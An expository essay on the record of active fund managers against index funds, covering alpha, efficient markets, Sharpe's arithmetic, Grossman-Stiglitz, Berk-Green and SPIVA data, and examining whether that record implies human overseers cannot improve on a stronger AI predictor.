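# What the record of active fund managers shows about experts second-guessing a stronger predictor

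## The argument and the terms it uses

An active manager is a professional who picks investments, usually company shares, in the hope of earning more than the market as a whole. These managers train for years, are paid well when they succeed, and get results unusually often, since a mutual fund (a pool of many savers' money under one manager) publishes its value every trading day. The simplest alternative is an index fund, which holds all the shares in a market index, such as the S&P 500 list of large American companies, charges very little, and requires no judgement about individual stocks. Most active managers earn less than index funds. The Princeton economist Burton Malkiel (2003) reported in *The Efficient Market Hypothesis and Its Critics* that, throughout the preceding decade, about three-quarters of active funds had failed to beat the index, and that the winners of one period were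 unlikely to win in the next.

If fund managers, with all their skill and motive, cannot improve on a market price, perhaps skilled people cannot improve on any system that predicts better than they do. An expert whose job is to catch a stronger AI system's mistakes would then do no better than the fund managers. Whether that follows depends on what the managers' record measures, and finance has fairly exact terms for this.

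### Returns, fees and alpha

A fund's benchmark is the index used to judge its return. Judging managers this way owes much to Eugene Fama, the Chicago economist most closely associated with the idea that market prices are hard to beat. Fortune's *What can you learn from Mr. Efficient Markets now* (2013) quotes the hedge fund manager Cliff Asness as saying that Fama's research means every manager must be compared with a passive index, and that "almost all fail over time".

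Gross return is what a fund's investments earn before fees and expenses, and net return is what reaches the investor. The difference alone can determine whether an investor does better than the index. Fortune (2016) compared an index fund that charged 0.05 per cent a year with hedge funds, which are private funds that typically charge 2 per cent a year plus 20 per cent of profits. The S&P 500 had returned about 6.5 per cent a year over eight years, and Fortune estimated that a typical hedge fund needed about 9 per cent gross to match it. That estimate looks low, because a fund that takes its 2 per cent first and then a fifth of what remains needs about 10.1 per cent (6.5 divided by 0.8, plus 2). On those terms a manager could beat the index by three points a year before fees and still leave the client with less than the index fund would have.

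Comparing a fund's raw return with an index's is also misleading when the fund takes more risk than the index. Alpha is the return a fund earns beyond that of a passive portfolio with the same exposures. Fama (1970), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, describes how the economist Michael Jensen made this comparison. Jensen calculated what an investor would have earned from a mixture of a riskless asset and the whole market with the same sensitivity to market swings as the fund. If r_f is the riskless return, r_m is the market's return and β is the sensitivity, the mixture earns r_f + β(r_m − r_f), and alpha is the fund's return minus that amount. For example, if the riskless asset pays 2 per cent, the market returns 8 per cent and the fund has a β of 1.2, the mixture earns 9.2 per cent. A fund that returned 9 per cent would have beaten the market by one percentage point but had an alpha of −0.2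 percentage points.

Jensen compared 115 mutual funds with the naive mixture over 1955–64, and the result depended heavily on whether returns were measured before or after costs. After all costs, the funds' ten-year returns fell short of the mixture by 14.6 per cent on average. Without the sales commission that investors paid on entry, the shortfall was 8.9 per cent. Adding back the funds' other published expenses reduced it to 2.5 per cent, and adding back estimated brokerage commissions as well put the average fund 0.09 per cent above the mixture. The stock-picking therefore about matched the market, and the shortfall came from costs. The last figure is uncertain because Jensen estimated commissions from how often the funds traded in an earlier period, and Fama thought the data too imprecise to show that managers never have special information. Still, an argument about whether people can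 improve on a price should rest on returns before costs.

### Efficient markets and efficient forecasters

The usual explanation for such a tie is the efficient market hypothesis, the claim that prices "fully reflect" available information, in Fama's phrase. CFA Institute, the professional body for investment analysts, describes three forms of it, roughly as follows. In the weak form, prices reflect all past prices and trading volumes. In the semi-strong form, they reflect all public information. In the strong form, they also reflect private information. Fama treated the hypothesis as an extreme benchmark and did not expect it to be literally true. He already had evidence that company officers and certain floor traders on the New York Stock Exchange profited from information only they had.

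Competition among traders moves information into prices. Chicago Booth's *Eugene Fama, efficient markets, and the Nobel Prize* explains this with the example of a signal that a share will be worth more later. Traders who notice the signal buy the share and bid up its price until it fully reflects the signal. A trader who has the same insight afterwards can no longer profit from it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the dangers of advanced AI, extended this idea beyond finance. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, defines an agent as epistemically efficient relative to you, within some domain, if you cannot predict the direction of its errors there. A superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) might still misjudge the number of hydrogen atoms in a star, but you should not expect to know beforehand that its estimate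 will be 10 per cent too high. Any reasoning that led you to that conclusion is also available to the AI, which would already have made the correction.

Yudkowsky's main present-day example is the short-term price of heavily traded assets. He says that anyone who claims to be able to repeatedly foresee 10 per cent moves in S&P 500 companies over a month is mistaken, even though moves of that size do occur. The market can be wrong, but people can't reliably tell in which direction.

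The words "relative to you" matter because a share price may be efficient relative to an amateur with a brokerage account and inefficient relative to a finance director who has seen the unpublished accounts. In finance, *How low-cost AI universal approximators reshape market efficiency* (2025) similarly treats efficiency as varying with traders' information and the complexity of the models they can run, and conjectures that cheap AI will force traders to meet a higher standard of efficiency. A modest advantage does not make someone efficient relative to you. *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, a later restatement of the idea on If Anyone Builds It, a website that accompanies a book Yudkowsky co-wrote, gives the example of a chess opponent who is only somewhat better than you. That opponent usually wins but still makes blunders that you correctly see as blunders. To be efficient relative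 to you, an opponent must be so much better that when a move looks bad to you, you should doubt your own analysis first.

### From the fund record to the overseer

Yudkowsky argues from the efficient market hypothesis and the competition behind it, not from the returns of fund managers. Others do argue from those returns, though to different conclusions. Jensen took the managers' failure as strong evidence for efficient markets because they were, he wrote, "extremely well endowed", with daily practice and wide contacts in business. Malkiel calls the performance of professionals the most direct and convincing test of market efficiency. His *Reflections on the Efficient Market Hypothesis* (2005) argues that if prices were often irrational and returns as predictable as critics claim, professionals should easily beat an index fund, and they do not.

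The psychologist Daniel Kahneman comes closest to connecting the fund managers' record with the question of experts and machines. In *Don't Blink! The Hazards of Confidence* (2011), which is about overconfidence among experts, he grants that fund managers are experienced and hard-working but compares their stock picking to rolling dice. My Money Blog's *The Hazards of Combining Overconfidence and Investing* reproduces the passage. In an interview excerpted by Farnam Street, a blog on decision-making, he says that algorithms often predict better than people. But he thinks an expert can be trusted if the environment is regular enough to learn from and the expert has had enough experience of it.

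Nobody appears to have published the whole argument, from fund managers' returns to the prospects of people who supervise AI, so the version below is a reconstruction from its parts. A stronger predictor is a market price, statistical model or AI system whose forecasts are on average better than the expert's. An overseer is a person who may accept, adjust or block a stronger predictor's output.

1. Fund managers are skilled and strongly motivated to beat the market.
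2. Market prices pool more information than any one manager has.
3. Most managers trail the index, and few winners repeat.
4. So skilled people cannot systematically improve on a predictor of this kind.
5. An AI system that predicts better than people is at least as hard to improve on.
6. So expert overseers cannot correct such a system by their own judgement.

Steps 1 and 3 together make the argument persuasive. Most failures of expert judgement can easily be explained by poor training, weak incentives or slow feedback, but these problems affect fund managers less than usual. If fund managers fail, the obstacle seems to be the predictor they are trying to beat.

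Separate evidence supports step 2. The economists Blume and Easley note that even very early studies of market efficiency compared the market's performance with that of experts, and that most found the market did at least as well. But a price that nobody can out-guess may still be a poor guide to what a company is worth. A reader commenting on Econlib's *EMH Update* (2016) argues that people buy shares for all sorts of reasons, and that others' failure to predict how those purchases will move the price does not make the price accurate. Strictly speaking, then, the fund record concerns how well today's price predicts later prices.

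Step 5, which extends the argument to AI, depends on the difference between predicting better on average and being efficient relative to the overseer. A system can have a lower average error and still make errors that a particular person can foresee, as a somewhat better chess player does. One unsigned comment on the Arbital entry objects to the whole concept on these grounds, because the systems people usually discuss are smarter than humans in some ways, while epistemic efficiency is closer to being smarter in every way. Another comment tries to prove that a superintelligence must be efficient at everything. It assumes that an AI never knowingly keeps a bias and that it predicts the leftover errors in its own forecasts better than people do. The AI could then predict any bias that people could, and would remove it. The logic holds, but the second assumption contains most of the conclusion,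 and a system that merely out-forecasts experts on average may not meet it.

### Cannot profit and cannot predict

Step 3 is that managers fail to earn more than the index, while step 4 is about whether they can tell when the price is wrong. Yudkowsky uses separate terms for these conditions. A price is efficient relative to you if you cannot predict its average future change, and inexploitable if you cannot profit from it, whether or not you can predict that change.

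House prices can be predictably wrong without giving a fund a way to profit. An investor who thinks a share is overpriced can sell it short, which means borrowing it, selling it, and hoping to buy it back later at a lower price. No one can do this with a particular house. Yudkowsky imagines a town with 10,000 houses for sale, 20,000 buyers convinced that prices only rise, and 10,000 hedge fund managers who expect the local oil business to collapse. The optimists bid against one another until half of them drop out. The managers are right, but they can't add to the supply of houses, so their opinion doesn't affect the price. Someone who already owns a house there can gain by selling it, and a sceptical buyer can save money by staying away, but no fund can get rich from the error. Underpriced houses are different, because anyone with cash can buy them. Such a market may therefore have many clearly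 overpriced houses and hardly any clearly underpriced ones.

Shares are usually easier to bet against, but not always. In early 2000 the technology company 3Com sold 5 per cent of its subsidiary Palm to the public and kept the rest. Investors were so enthusiastic about Palm that 3Com's remaining stake had a market value well above that of 3Com itself, which implied that the rest of 3Com's business had negative value. Malkiel, who defends market efficiency, accepts that this pricing was irrational and that people could recognise it at the time. The obvious trade was to sell Palm short and buy 3Com, but it failed because there were too few Palm shares to borrow.

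Malkiel can accept the case because he defines a market as efficient if investors cannot earn above-average returns without accepting above-average risks. Prices in such a market can still be seriously wrong. *Game-Theoretic Capital Asset Pricing in Continuous Time* (2018) goes further and drops information from the efficient market hypothesis altogether. Its version doesn't require prices to be good estimates of anything, only that a speculator will not become very rich relative to an index. The hypothesis predicts an event at level α if some trading strategy that never runs into debt guarantees that either the speculator ends with at least 1/α times the value of the index or the event happens. At α = 0.01, if the event did not happen, the speculator would end with at least 100 times the value of the index, so one may expect the event.

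For large, heavily traded companies over short periods the gap is narrow, and Yudkowsky confines his example to such prices. A trader who could foresee a 10 per cent move in one of them could almost certainly profit from it. Small predictable movements may not be profitable. Malkiel cites work by the economists Andrew Lo and Craig MacKinlay, who found that short-run stock returns are not wholly random and show some momentum, but he answers that the effect is too small to cover the cost of trading on it. Both claims may be right. A manager with a slight ability to predict, worth less than the commissions needed to use it, will have the same disappointing net return as a manager with none.

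The gap between judging a price correctly and profiting from it does not mean that every losing manager was right. During the internet boom of the late 1990s, many professionals held more technology stock than the index did, so they shared the market's mistake. Those who doubted the prices still had reason to hold back. A trader who sells a share short at twice its proper value can be ruined if other buyers will pay three times that value, and clients tend to withdraw their money well before the price falls. An overseer asked only whether Palm was overpriced in early 2000 would not have needed to borrow shares or keep clients patient, but a fund manager who made the same correct judgment had no return to show for it.

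## Why the average manager must trail the index

Part of step 3, the poor showing of active managers against the index, follows from arithmetic and would occur however skilled the managers were. The economist William Sharpe pointed out in 1991 that investors who try to beat a market must, as a group, earn less than investors who simply hold it. He wrote that this depends only on "the laws of addition, subtraction, multiplication and division".

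Suppose all the shares in a market are worth 100 units. Index investors own 40 units, which gives them 40 per cent of every company, and active investors own the other 60. Sharpe counted investors as active if they held anything other than the whole market in its exact proportions. Over the next year the market returns 10 per cent, so the 100 units become 110. The index investors' 40 per cent is now worth 44 units. The active investors own the remaining 66, so they have also gained 10 per cent.

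The same reasoning works for any split. If index investors own a fraction w of the market, the market's return r_m is the weighted average w × r_index + (1 − w) × r_active. Since r_index equals r_m, r_active must too.

If index and active investors both earn 10 per cent before costs, index investors who pay 0.05 per cent a year keep 9.95 per cent, and active investors who pay 0.8 per cent keep 9.2 per cent. That gap of 0.75 percentage points is roughly realistic. Elm Wealth (2023), a wealth manager, puts the difference in average expenses between American active and index share funds at about 0.6 points a year, and active managers also pay more in commissions because they trade more.

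This calculation does not depend on the managers' skill. Suppose a skilled third of the active money, 20 units, earns 13 per cent, a gain of 2.6 units. The whole market gained 10 units and the index investors took 4 of them, so the other 40 active units share 3.4, a return of 8.5 per cent. If the weaker investors then hire better analysts and catch up, the skilled investors' lead shrinks and the active average stays at 10 per cent. Similarly, if every player at a poker table were replaced with a champion, the players as a group would still win nothing, and they would lose money if the house charged for the seats.

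### What the arithmetic leaves open

Sharpe's result fixes the return on the average actively managed dollar, but not how many managers beat the index. Suppose the 60 active units belong to 60 managers with one unit each, and 45 of them earn 11 per cent while 15 earn 7 per cent. The average is 10 per cent, as Sharpe's result requires, but after costs of 0.8 per cent the 45 keep 10.2 per cent and beat the index fund. Three-quarters of managers could do this every year, provided that the rest trailed by enough. The opposite is also possible, with a few large winners and a majority who trail even before costs. Malkiel reports that about three-quarters of funds fell short, which the arithmetic makes unsurprising but doesn't guarantee.

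Professional managers are also only part of the active group. Sharpe's definition includes amateurs with brokerage accounts, pension funds that trade to match their liabilities, and anyone who sells shares to pay for a house. If professional funds hold 30 of the 60 active units and earn 11 per cent before costs, everyone else in the group must earn 9 per cent. The funds would keep 10.2 per cent after costs and beat the index, at the expense of the other active investors.

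This may happen in some parts of the industry. Pedersen (2018), in *Sharpening the Arithmetic of Active Management*, cites a working paper by Gerakos, Linnainmaa and Morse, who found that managers working for large institutions beat their benchmarks by 0.86 percentage points a year before fees and 0.42 points after them. For mutual funds, which serve ordinary savers, the estimates he reports vary with the sample and the benchmark. Some show the funds matching the market before fees and trailing it afterwards, while others show them beating it before fees and matching it afterwards.

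The Investment Adviser Association's *Sharpe's Arithmetic Doesn't Add Up* draws on a review of the evidence by a researcher named Warren, who warns that the average active manager's net performance does not directly test Sharpe's proposition. The association represents firms that sell investment advice, so it has an interest in the debate. The warning is still sound, because Sharpe's claim is about all active investors together and a study of mutual funds measures only one group of them.

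### When index investors have to trade

Sharpe's derivation assumes that index investors already hold their exact slice of the market and can keep it without trading on worse terms than anyone else. Pedersen objects that this can't be true for long, because companies go public, issue more shares, buy some back and delist, and an investor who wants to keep 40 per cent of everything must trade each time. He calculates that someone who bought every listed American share in 1926 and never traded again would have owned only about 60 per cent of the market ten years later. Keeping a constant slice of the American market between 1926 and 2015 meant trading about 5.3 per cent of its value a year.

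This trading can cost index investors money when, for example, a company first lists its shares. Companies usually sell their first shares for 10 to 20 per cent less than the price at which the shares then trade. An index investor who waits until the shares are on the exchange pays the higher price, often to an active investor who bought at the offer price.

Taking part in the offer doesn't solve the problem for index investors, because they ask for the same fraction of every new issue. Active investors study the companies and apply only for shares that look cheap. Those issues attract too many applications, so index investors get fewer of the cheap shares than they wanted but all the overpriced ones they asked for. Pedersen multiplies new listings of 1.2 per cent of the market a year by a typical discount of 15 per cent to estimate a cost of about 0.18 percentage points a year. He calls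 the estimate rough because not all the new listings in his data were first sales to the public.

Changes to an index have a similar effect. When a company joins the S&P 500, every fund that tracks the index buys its shares at about the same time. Petajisto found that these shares rose by 8.8 per cent on average between the announcement and the day of joining, and that shares leaving the index fell by 15.1 per cent. Active investors can buy early and sell to the index funds at the higher price. This cost doesn't make an index fund trail its index, because the index adds the new share at the same higher price. Petajisto estimated the cost at 0.21 to 0.28 percentage points a year for the S&P 500 and 0.38 to 0.77 for the Russell 2000, an index of smaller companies. His turnover data end in 2005, so today's cost may be different.

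These losses go to active investors, which changes the earlier example. Suppose index investors lose 0.25 points a year this way. On their 40 units that is 0.1 units, which adds about 0.17 points to the return on the 60 active units. After costs, index investors keep 9.70 per cent and active investors about 9.37 per cent. The gap narrows from 0.75 points to 0.33, but the average active investor still trails. The two groups would tie if index investors lost 0.45 points a year.

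Pedersen also builds a small model in which shares inside the index cost more than similar shares outside it, because index investors buy only the former. If the extra price is 10 per cent, the outside shares return more each year by roughly 10 per cent of the sum of three rates: the dividend yield, the fraction of index shares that drop out each year, and the fraction of outside shares that join. With rates of 3, 1 and 2 per cent, the advantage is 0.6 points a year. In his main example, index investors hold 40 per cent of the shares in the index, and active investors, who hold both sorts of share, beat them by 0.49 points a year before fees. The advantage grows as more money moves into index funds. These numbers are illustrations, and Pedersen says that realistic versions remain to be worked out.

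Pedersen is a principal at AQR, a firm that sells active management, but he thinks active managers as a group can add only a little value before fees, possibly less than they typically charge. He also says his article is no excuse for high fees. If he is right, Sharpe's claim that the average active manager must trail the index needs an exception for when index investors lose a good deal in trading, but the practical advice to most savers stays the same.

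His argument implies that fund returns are an imperfect measure of judgement. A manager who buys a share because index funds will have to buy it next week is predicting what index funds will do, and she needn't have any view about what the company is worth. Choosing among new listings, by contrast, requires some analysis of the companies. Active managers might beat index investors slightly through either activity, and the average return alone would not show which.

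Pedersen then considers a market in which nobody does any analysis. Every investor would take a proportional share of every new issue at whatever price the seller asked, so almost anyone could list a company at almost any price. He expects this would lead to a boom, a wave of bankruptcies and then a collapse of confidence that would leave even good companies unable to raise money. Index funds can safely accept market prices because other people have examined them.

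### Why research must earn a reward

Traders need a reason to do research. Grossman and Stiglitz (1980) argue in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* that prices cannot contain all available information if information costs money to gather. If they did, a trader who paid for research would learn nothing she couldn't learn from the price for free, so she and everyone else would stop paying. But if nobody did research, the first trader to pay for it could profit from information that prices didn't contain, so that situation couldn't last either.

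Their model has a safe asset and a risky one. The return on the risky asset is the sum of two parts. A trader can learn one part in advance by paying a cost c, but nobody can foresee the other. Informed traders, those who have paid, buy more when they learn that the return will be high, and this raises the price. Uninformed traders know that a high price may mean good news, but they can't be sure, because the supply of the asset also varies at random and a shortage raises the price too.

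This random variation keeps the price from revealing everything the informed traders know, which makes research worth paying for. As more traders pay for information, the price reveals more of it, and the advantage of having it shrinks until it just covers the cost. At that point some traders pay and others don't, and both groups are equally well off after costs.

Grossman and Stiglitz can calculate how much the price reveals in that balance. Let ρ² be the squared correlation between the price and what informed traders know, so that 1 means the price reveals all of it and 0 means none. Then

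ρ² = 1 − (e^(2ac) − 1)/n

where a measures how much traders dislike risk and n is the variance of the discoverable part of the return divided by the variance of the undiscoverable part. If the two parts vary equally, n is 1. With a × c at 0.05, ρ² is about 0.89. Doubling the cost of research reduces it to about 0.78. The amount of random variation in supply doesn't appear in the formula at all. Extra randomness hides more of the informed traders' knowledge, but this makes research more profitable, and enough new traders take it up to cancel the effect.

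The formula comes from one worked example with convenient assumptions about risk and normally distributed returns. Grossman and Stiglitz say they could not prove their conjectures in general. The underlying argument requires only that research costs something and that people won't pay for it indefinitely without a return.

A well-informed minority of active investors can beat the market year after year before costs, even though, by Sharpe's arithmetic, the average active dollar earns only the market return before costs. The minority's gains can come from other active investors. Pedersen lists investors who trade because they need cash, must follow institutional rules, want to hedge a risk or have fallen for a fashionable company. Sharpe counts these investors as active too, so their losses offset the researchers' gains. Researchers can also gain from index investors who trade at bad prices.

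Even that minority may do no better than other investors once research costs are deducted. In the model, informed traders can predict the return better than uninformed traders, but the two groups are equally well off after research costs. Someone who compared them on that basis might conclude that the knowledge was worthless.

### How fund size can hide skill

Net returns may also hide skill among the fund managers themselves. Berk and Green (2004), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets*, assume that managers differ in ability and that a manager's advantage gets harder to use as the fund grows, because large orders push up the price of whatever the fund is buying and a manager with more money has to spread her research over more companies. They also assume that investors move money into any fund they expect to beat its benchmark after fees, and out of any fund they expect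 to trail it.

Suppose a manager's stock-picking earns an alpha of 3 per cent on the first dollar, before costs. Her costs rise by 0.02 percentage points for every $1 million she manages, and her fee is 1 per cent. With $20 million her costs are 0.4 per cent, so her investors earn 1.6 per cent more than the benchmark. Other investors notice and send her money. At $60 million the advantage has fallen to 0.8 per cent, and money keeps coming in. At $100 million her costs reach 2 per cent, which together with the fee uses up the whole 3 per cent. Her investors now earn no more than the benchmark, so new money stops arriving.

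A manager who earns 5 per cent on the first dollar goes through the same process and stops growing at $200 million.

| | Less able manager | More able manager |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alpha on the first dollar | 3% | 5% |
| Fund size when money stops arriving | $100 million | $200 million |
| Costs at that size | 2% | 4% |
| Fee | 1% | 1% |
| Alpha left for investors | 0% | 0% |
| Manager's yearly fee income | $1 million | $2 million |

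Investors get the same result from both funds, but the more skilled manager runs a larger fund and earns more. Berk and Green compare this with ordinary companies. A firm with excellent projects raises money on the same terms as any other, so its lenders don't earn unusual returns, but nobody concludes that all firms have equally good projects.

Nobody in the model knows a manager's ability at the start, so investors estimate it from her returns. After year t, they revise their estimate by the fund's latest net return above the benchmark, multiplied by ω/(γ + tω). Here γ measures their initial confidence and ω measures how informative one year's return is. Berk and Green set these at 277 and 25. If a new fund beats its benchmark by 10 points in its first year, the multiplier is about 0.083 and the estimate of ability rises by 0.83 points. The less able manager's estimate would rise from 3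 to 3.83 per cent, and her fund would grow from $100 million to about $141 million. The same excess return in her tenth year would raise the estimate by only 0.47 points, because investors would already have a long record to judge her by.

At $141 million her expected alpha is zero again. After her excellent year, investors reasonably concluded that she was better than they had thought, and the money they sent removed her advantage. The model therefore predicts that past winners won't keep outperforming for their investors, even when some managers are much better than others.

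Managers can also obscure their skill by indexing part of their own funds. The less able manager in the example earns the most by actively investing only $75 million, since beyond that point each extra dollar costs more to manage than it earns. If she puts any further money into the index and still charges 1 per cent on everything, her fund grows to $112.5 million and her income to $1.125 million. Investors again earn no alpha. A third of her fund now copies the index, so the fund's return is closer to the index's than the return on her own stock picks is.

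Berk and Green then adjusted the average ability of new managers, and how much it varied, until their model roughly matched how many American funds survived their early years and how strongly investors responded to good returns. In the best fit, the average alpha was 6.5 per cent on the first dollar, and about 80 per cent of managers could earn more than their fee on it. They inferred this from the behaviour of investors, who may misjudge managers, and they chose the match by eye. The result still shows that a very large amount of skill is compatible with no net alpha.

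#### Objections to the model

The calculation depends on returns falling as funds grow. Reuter and Zitzewitz (2021) tested this in the working paper *How Much Does Size Erode Mutual Fund Performance*, using fund ratings from the research firm Morningstar. Funds just above and just below the cutoff for a better rating have nearly identical past returns, but those above it attract more money, so comparing the two groups separates the effect of size from the effect of skill. They found "little evidence that fund size erodes fund returns". If they are right, money could keep flowing to a skilled manager without removing her advantage, and the lack of net alpha would again suggest a lack of skill.

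Another objection concerns changes in a fund's size between investors' decisions. As its holdings rise or fall in value, the fund moves away from the size at which alpha is zero. Farnsworth (2025), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets (Revisited)*, argues that Berk and Green account for these changes incorrectly. He offers a different model, in which investors gradually learn whether managers can do what they claim, and says it also produces realistic flows of money. So the fact that investors chase good returns doesn't by itself confirm Berk and Green's model.

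Average returns are also a problem for the model, which predicts that funds will match their benchmarks after fees. Fama and his colleague Kenneth French found that funds fell short, by about the amount of the fees according to Pedersen's summary. Berk and Green assume that managers' trades don't affect the benchmark, but by Sharpe's arithmetic, if funds beat the market before fees by enough to cover what they charge, investors outside the funds must lose the same amount relative to the market. There may be enough such investors, but Berk and Green don't identify them.

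### Which returns are evidence of ability

The combined shortfall of active investors after costs doesn't measure their ability, because it would be just as large if every one of them became twice as good at choosing shares. If Berk and Green are right, the average investor's net return from a single fund is also uninformative about ability once investors have had time to respond. The same would also be true of the failure of last year's winners to repeat, which economists have often taken to mean that the first success was luck.

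Returns before costs are better evidence, but a result of zero is still ambiguous. Jensen's near-tie, for instance, did not account for whatever his funds lost by moving prices against themselves when they traded. In the example above, the more able manager loses 4 of her 5 points to rising costs, and much of that loss could come from such price moves. A positive result is easier to interpret. Managers who reliably earn more than the benchmark before fees, without taking more risk, have foreseen something about prices, even if it was only what index funds would have to buy.

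Some measurements would distinguish skilled from unskilled managers even if competition among investors eliminated every advantage in net returns. One is the number of dollars a manager adds before fees, which was twice as large for the more able manager in the example. Another is how her chosen shares perform before trading costs. A researcher can also test whether the best managers' returns are better than luck alone would produce, although that requires estimating how much returns vary by chance.

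Step 4 claims that skilled people cannot systematically improve on a predictor like the market price. The average net return can't support that claim, because it would be the same whether or not they could. Grossman and Stiglitz give a reason to think the strictest version is false. If research costs money and nobody could improve on the price even before paying for it, nobody would do the research that makes the price hard to beat. A weaker version could still be true, in which competition lets people improve on the price by about enough to cover the cost of their research. That would explain why managers don't enrich their clients, but step 4 claims more than that.

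None of this shows that the typical manager is skilled. Grossman and Stiglitz's argument requires only that some traders, possibly a small minority, be well informed, and Berk and Green's figure of 80 per cent depends on an assumption that Reuter and Zitzewitz could not confirm. Step 4 may still be true of most managers.

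## Counts of funds that beat their benchmarks

The usual evidence for step 3, that most managers trail the index, is a count of how many beat it and how many don't. Ganti's *Measuring the Managers* traces such studies back to 1933, when Alfred Cowles published *Can Stock Market Forecasters Forecast?* Cowles ran statistical tests on the best individual records, found no demonstration of skill, and thought the records "more probably were results of chance".

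Jensen's 1968 comparison of funds with the market gave averages, so it showed how far the typical fund fell short after costs but not how many funds did. The counts people quote today mostly give the number of funds that trailed an index, but not by how much.

### How S&P and Morningstar count

S&P Dow Jones Indices, the company behind the S&P 500, has published a scorecard called SPIVA (S&P Indices Versus Active) since 2002. Tim Edwards explains the method in the company's short video *SPIVA By the Numbers*. He and his colleagues list every active fund that investors could buy at the start of a period and give each category of fund an index as its benchmark. At the end of the period, they count the funds that survived and beat their benchmark. They treat every other fund as an underperformer, including those that closed or merged during the period.

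Counting closed funds as losers avoids survivorship bias, the error of counting only funds that still exist. The bias is large over long periods. *SPIVA U.S. Scorecard* (Ganti, Di Gioia and Didio, 2025) followed 758 large-cap funds, which buy the shares of large companies, for the 20 years to June 2025. About 263 survived, and about 68 of those beat the S&P 500. Among the survivors alone, 74 per cent trailed the index, but SPIVA's figure is 91 per cent because it also counts the closed funds as losers.

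That rule may overcorrect, because it counts a fund that beat the index for 15 years and then merged into another the same as one that shut after losing its clients' money. Still, Ganti notes that the worst quarter of funds in one five-year period usually has the most closures in the next, so most closed funds had probably trailed the index. The share of funds that trailed would be 74 per cent if the closed funds had done as well as the survivors, and 91 per cent if all the closed funds had trailed. The true share is probably nearer 91 per cent.

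Morningstar's *US Active/Passive Barometer Report* (2026) also counts closed funds as failures, but it compares active funds with real index funds, since nobody can buy an index itself. An active fund succeeds if it beats the average after-fee return of index funds of the same type, weighted by the money in each.

The choice of benchmark makes little difference for funds that invest in large American companies, because index funds in that category are very cheap. The failure rate for active large-cap funds was 87 per cent in Morningstar's data for the ten years to June 2026, and 86 per cent in SPIVA's for the ten years to June 2025.

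The agreement between S&P and Morningstar matters because S&P Dow Jones Indices earns money from indices and benefits when savers prefer index funds. Morningstar's fund data and ratings business depends partly on people who want to choose between funds, so it has less reason to make choosing look hopeless. S&P's commercial interest could still affect which figures it emphasizes. It leads with large-cap funds, its largest category and one of the hardest for active managers.

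### The latest results

In 2025, 79 per cent of active American large-cap funds trailed the S&P 500, the fourth-worst result in 25 years. *SPIVA U.S. Mid-Year 2026* (Ganti, Flaherty and Didio, 2026) puts the rate for the first half of 2026 at 67 per cent. Over the 25 years, a majority of large-cap funds beat the index only in 2005, 2007 and 2009. An average of 64 per cent trailed it each year from 2001 to 2024, according to *SPIVA U.S. Scorecard* (Ganti, Edwards and colleagues).

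Failure rates are usually higher over longer periods. The percentages below are from Ganti and colleagues and cover periods ending in June 2025.

| Funds behind their benchmark | 1 year | 5 years | 10 years | 15 years | 20 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large companies | 73% | 87% | 86% | 88% | 91% |
| Medium-sized companies | 37% | 74% | 77% | 84% | 89% |
| Small companies | 41% | 62% | 78% | 85% | 88% |

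The share of funds that trail their index can rise with the length of the period even if managers do not get worse. Suppose a fund earns an average of 1 percentage point a year less than its index, and the yearly gap has a standard deviation of 4 points. If the years are independent and normally distributed, the probability that the fund trails after T years is Φ(0.25 × √T), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That is 60 per cent after one year, 79 per cent after ten and 87 per cent after twenty. The probability rises because luck tends to cancel out over time while the average shortfall accumulates. The manager may be as good as the market at choosing shares, with fees and trading costs accounting for the whole 1-point shortfall.

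Other countries' results are similar over long periods. Pineros (2026), in the S&P blog post *2025*, reported that 81.8 per cent of active European equity funds trailed their benchmarks in 2025 and 97.0 per cent did so over ten years. Results for single years vary more between countries. S&P Dow Jones Indices found that 43 per cent of funds in China and 94 per cent in South Africa trailed their home markets in 2025.

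Morningstar's ten-year success rates also differ by what the funds buy. Overall, 25 per cent of active funds survived and beat their index-fund rivals over the decade to June 2026. The rate was 20 per cent for American shares, 27 per cent for foreign and global shares, 43 per cent for real estate and 45 per cent for bonds.

### How much fees explain

If fees alone explained these results, most funds would beat their benchmarks before fees. *SPIVA Institutional Scorecard*, by Ganti, Di Gioia and Flaherty, compares returns before fees with benchmarks for the ten years to December 2025. It covers mutual funds, institutional accounts (run for large clients that can negotiate lower fees) and wrap accounts (which give smaller investors access to professional managers).

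| | Behind before fees | Behind after fees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equity mutual funds | 71% | 87% |
| Equity institutional accounts | 72% | 80% |
| Equity wrap accounts | 80% | 95% |
| Bond mutual funds | 38% | 73% |
| Bond institutional accounts | 42% | 50% |
| Bond wrap accounts | 57% | 95% |

Fees don't explain most of the equity result. Adding them back moves only 16 in every 100 equity mutual funds from behind the benchmark to ahead of it, and 71 remain behind. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *SPIVA Institutional Scorecard* for the ten years to 2022 reports similar figures, with 73 per cent of equity mutual funds and 69 per cent of equity institutional accounts behind before fees.

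Returns "before fees" still reflect trading costs. For mutual funds, Ganti and colleagues added back each fund's published yearly expenses, but not the commissions it paid when trading or the losses it suffered by pushing prices against itself. Jensen's funds matched the market only after he added back commissions as well as published expenses. Trading is much cheaper now than it was in the 1950s and 1960s, so trading costs probably explain less of the gap, but we can't tell from the scorecard how much they explain.

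Morningstar sorted active funds by fee and found that, over ten years, 33 per cent of the cheapest fifth succeeded, compared with 20 per cent of the most expensive fifth. Among large-cap funds the rates were 22 and 9 per cent. Cheap funds may differ from expensive ones in other ways, but the comparison again suggests that fees matter a good deal and that most funds would fail even if their fees were low.

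Managers report the results of institutional accounts themselves, and fewer report returns after fees than before them, so the two columns cover somewhat different groups of accounts. Managers with poor records also have a reason not to report at all, which would make institutional accounts look better than they are. The true share that trailed their benchmarks before fees may therefore be higher than 72 per cent.

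S&P's count seems to conflict with the working paper that Pedersen cited, in which institutional managers beat their benchmarks. Both results could be right, since that paper measured an average return and S&P counted accounts. A few large accounts that do very well can raise the average while most accounts trail. The benchmarks may also differ, and the two results are not enough to show which is the better measure of these managers.

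#### Why bond funds look better

Most bond mutual funds beat their benchmarks before fees, but most trailed them after fees. Fees affect this count more for bond funds than for equity funds because bond funds' returns are closer together. In 2025 the gap between the 75th- and 25th-percentile funds was, on average, a fifth as wide for bonds as for equities. When funds finish within a few tenths of a percentage point of their benchmark, a half-point fee moves many of them from above it to below it.

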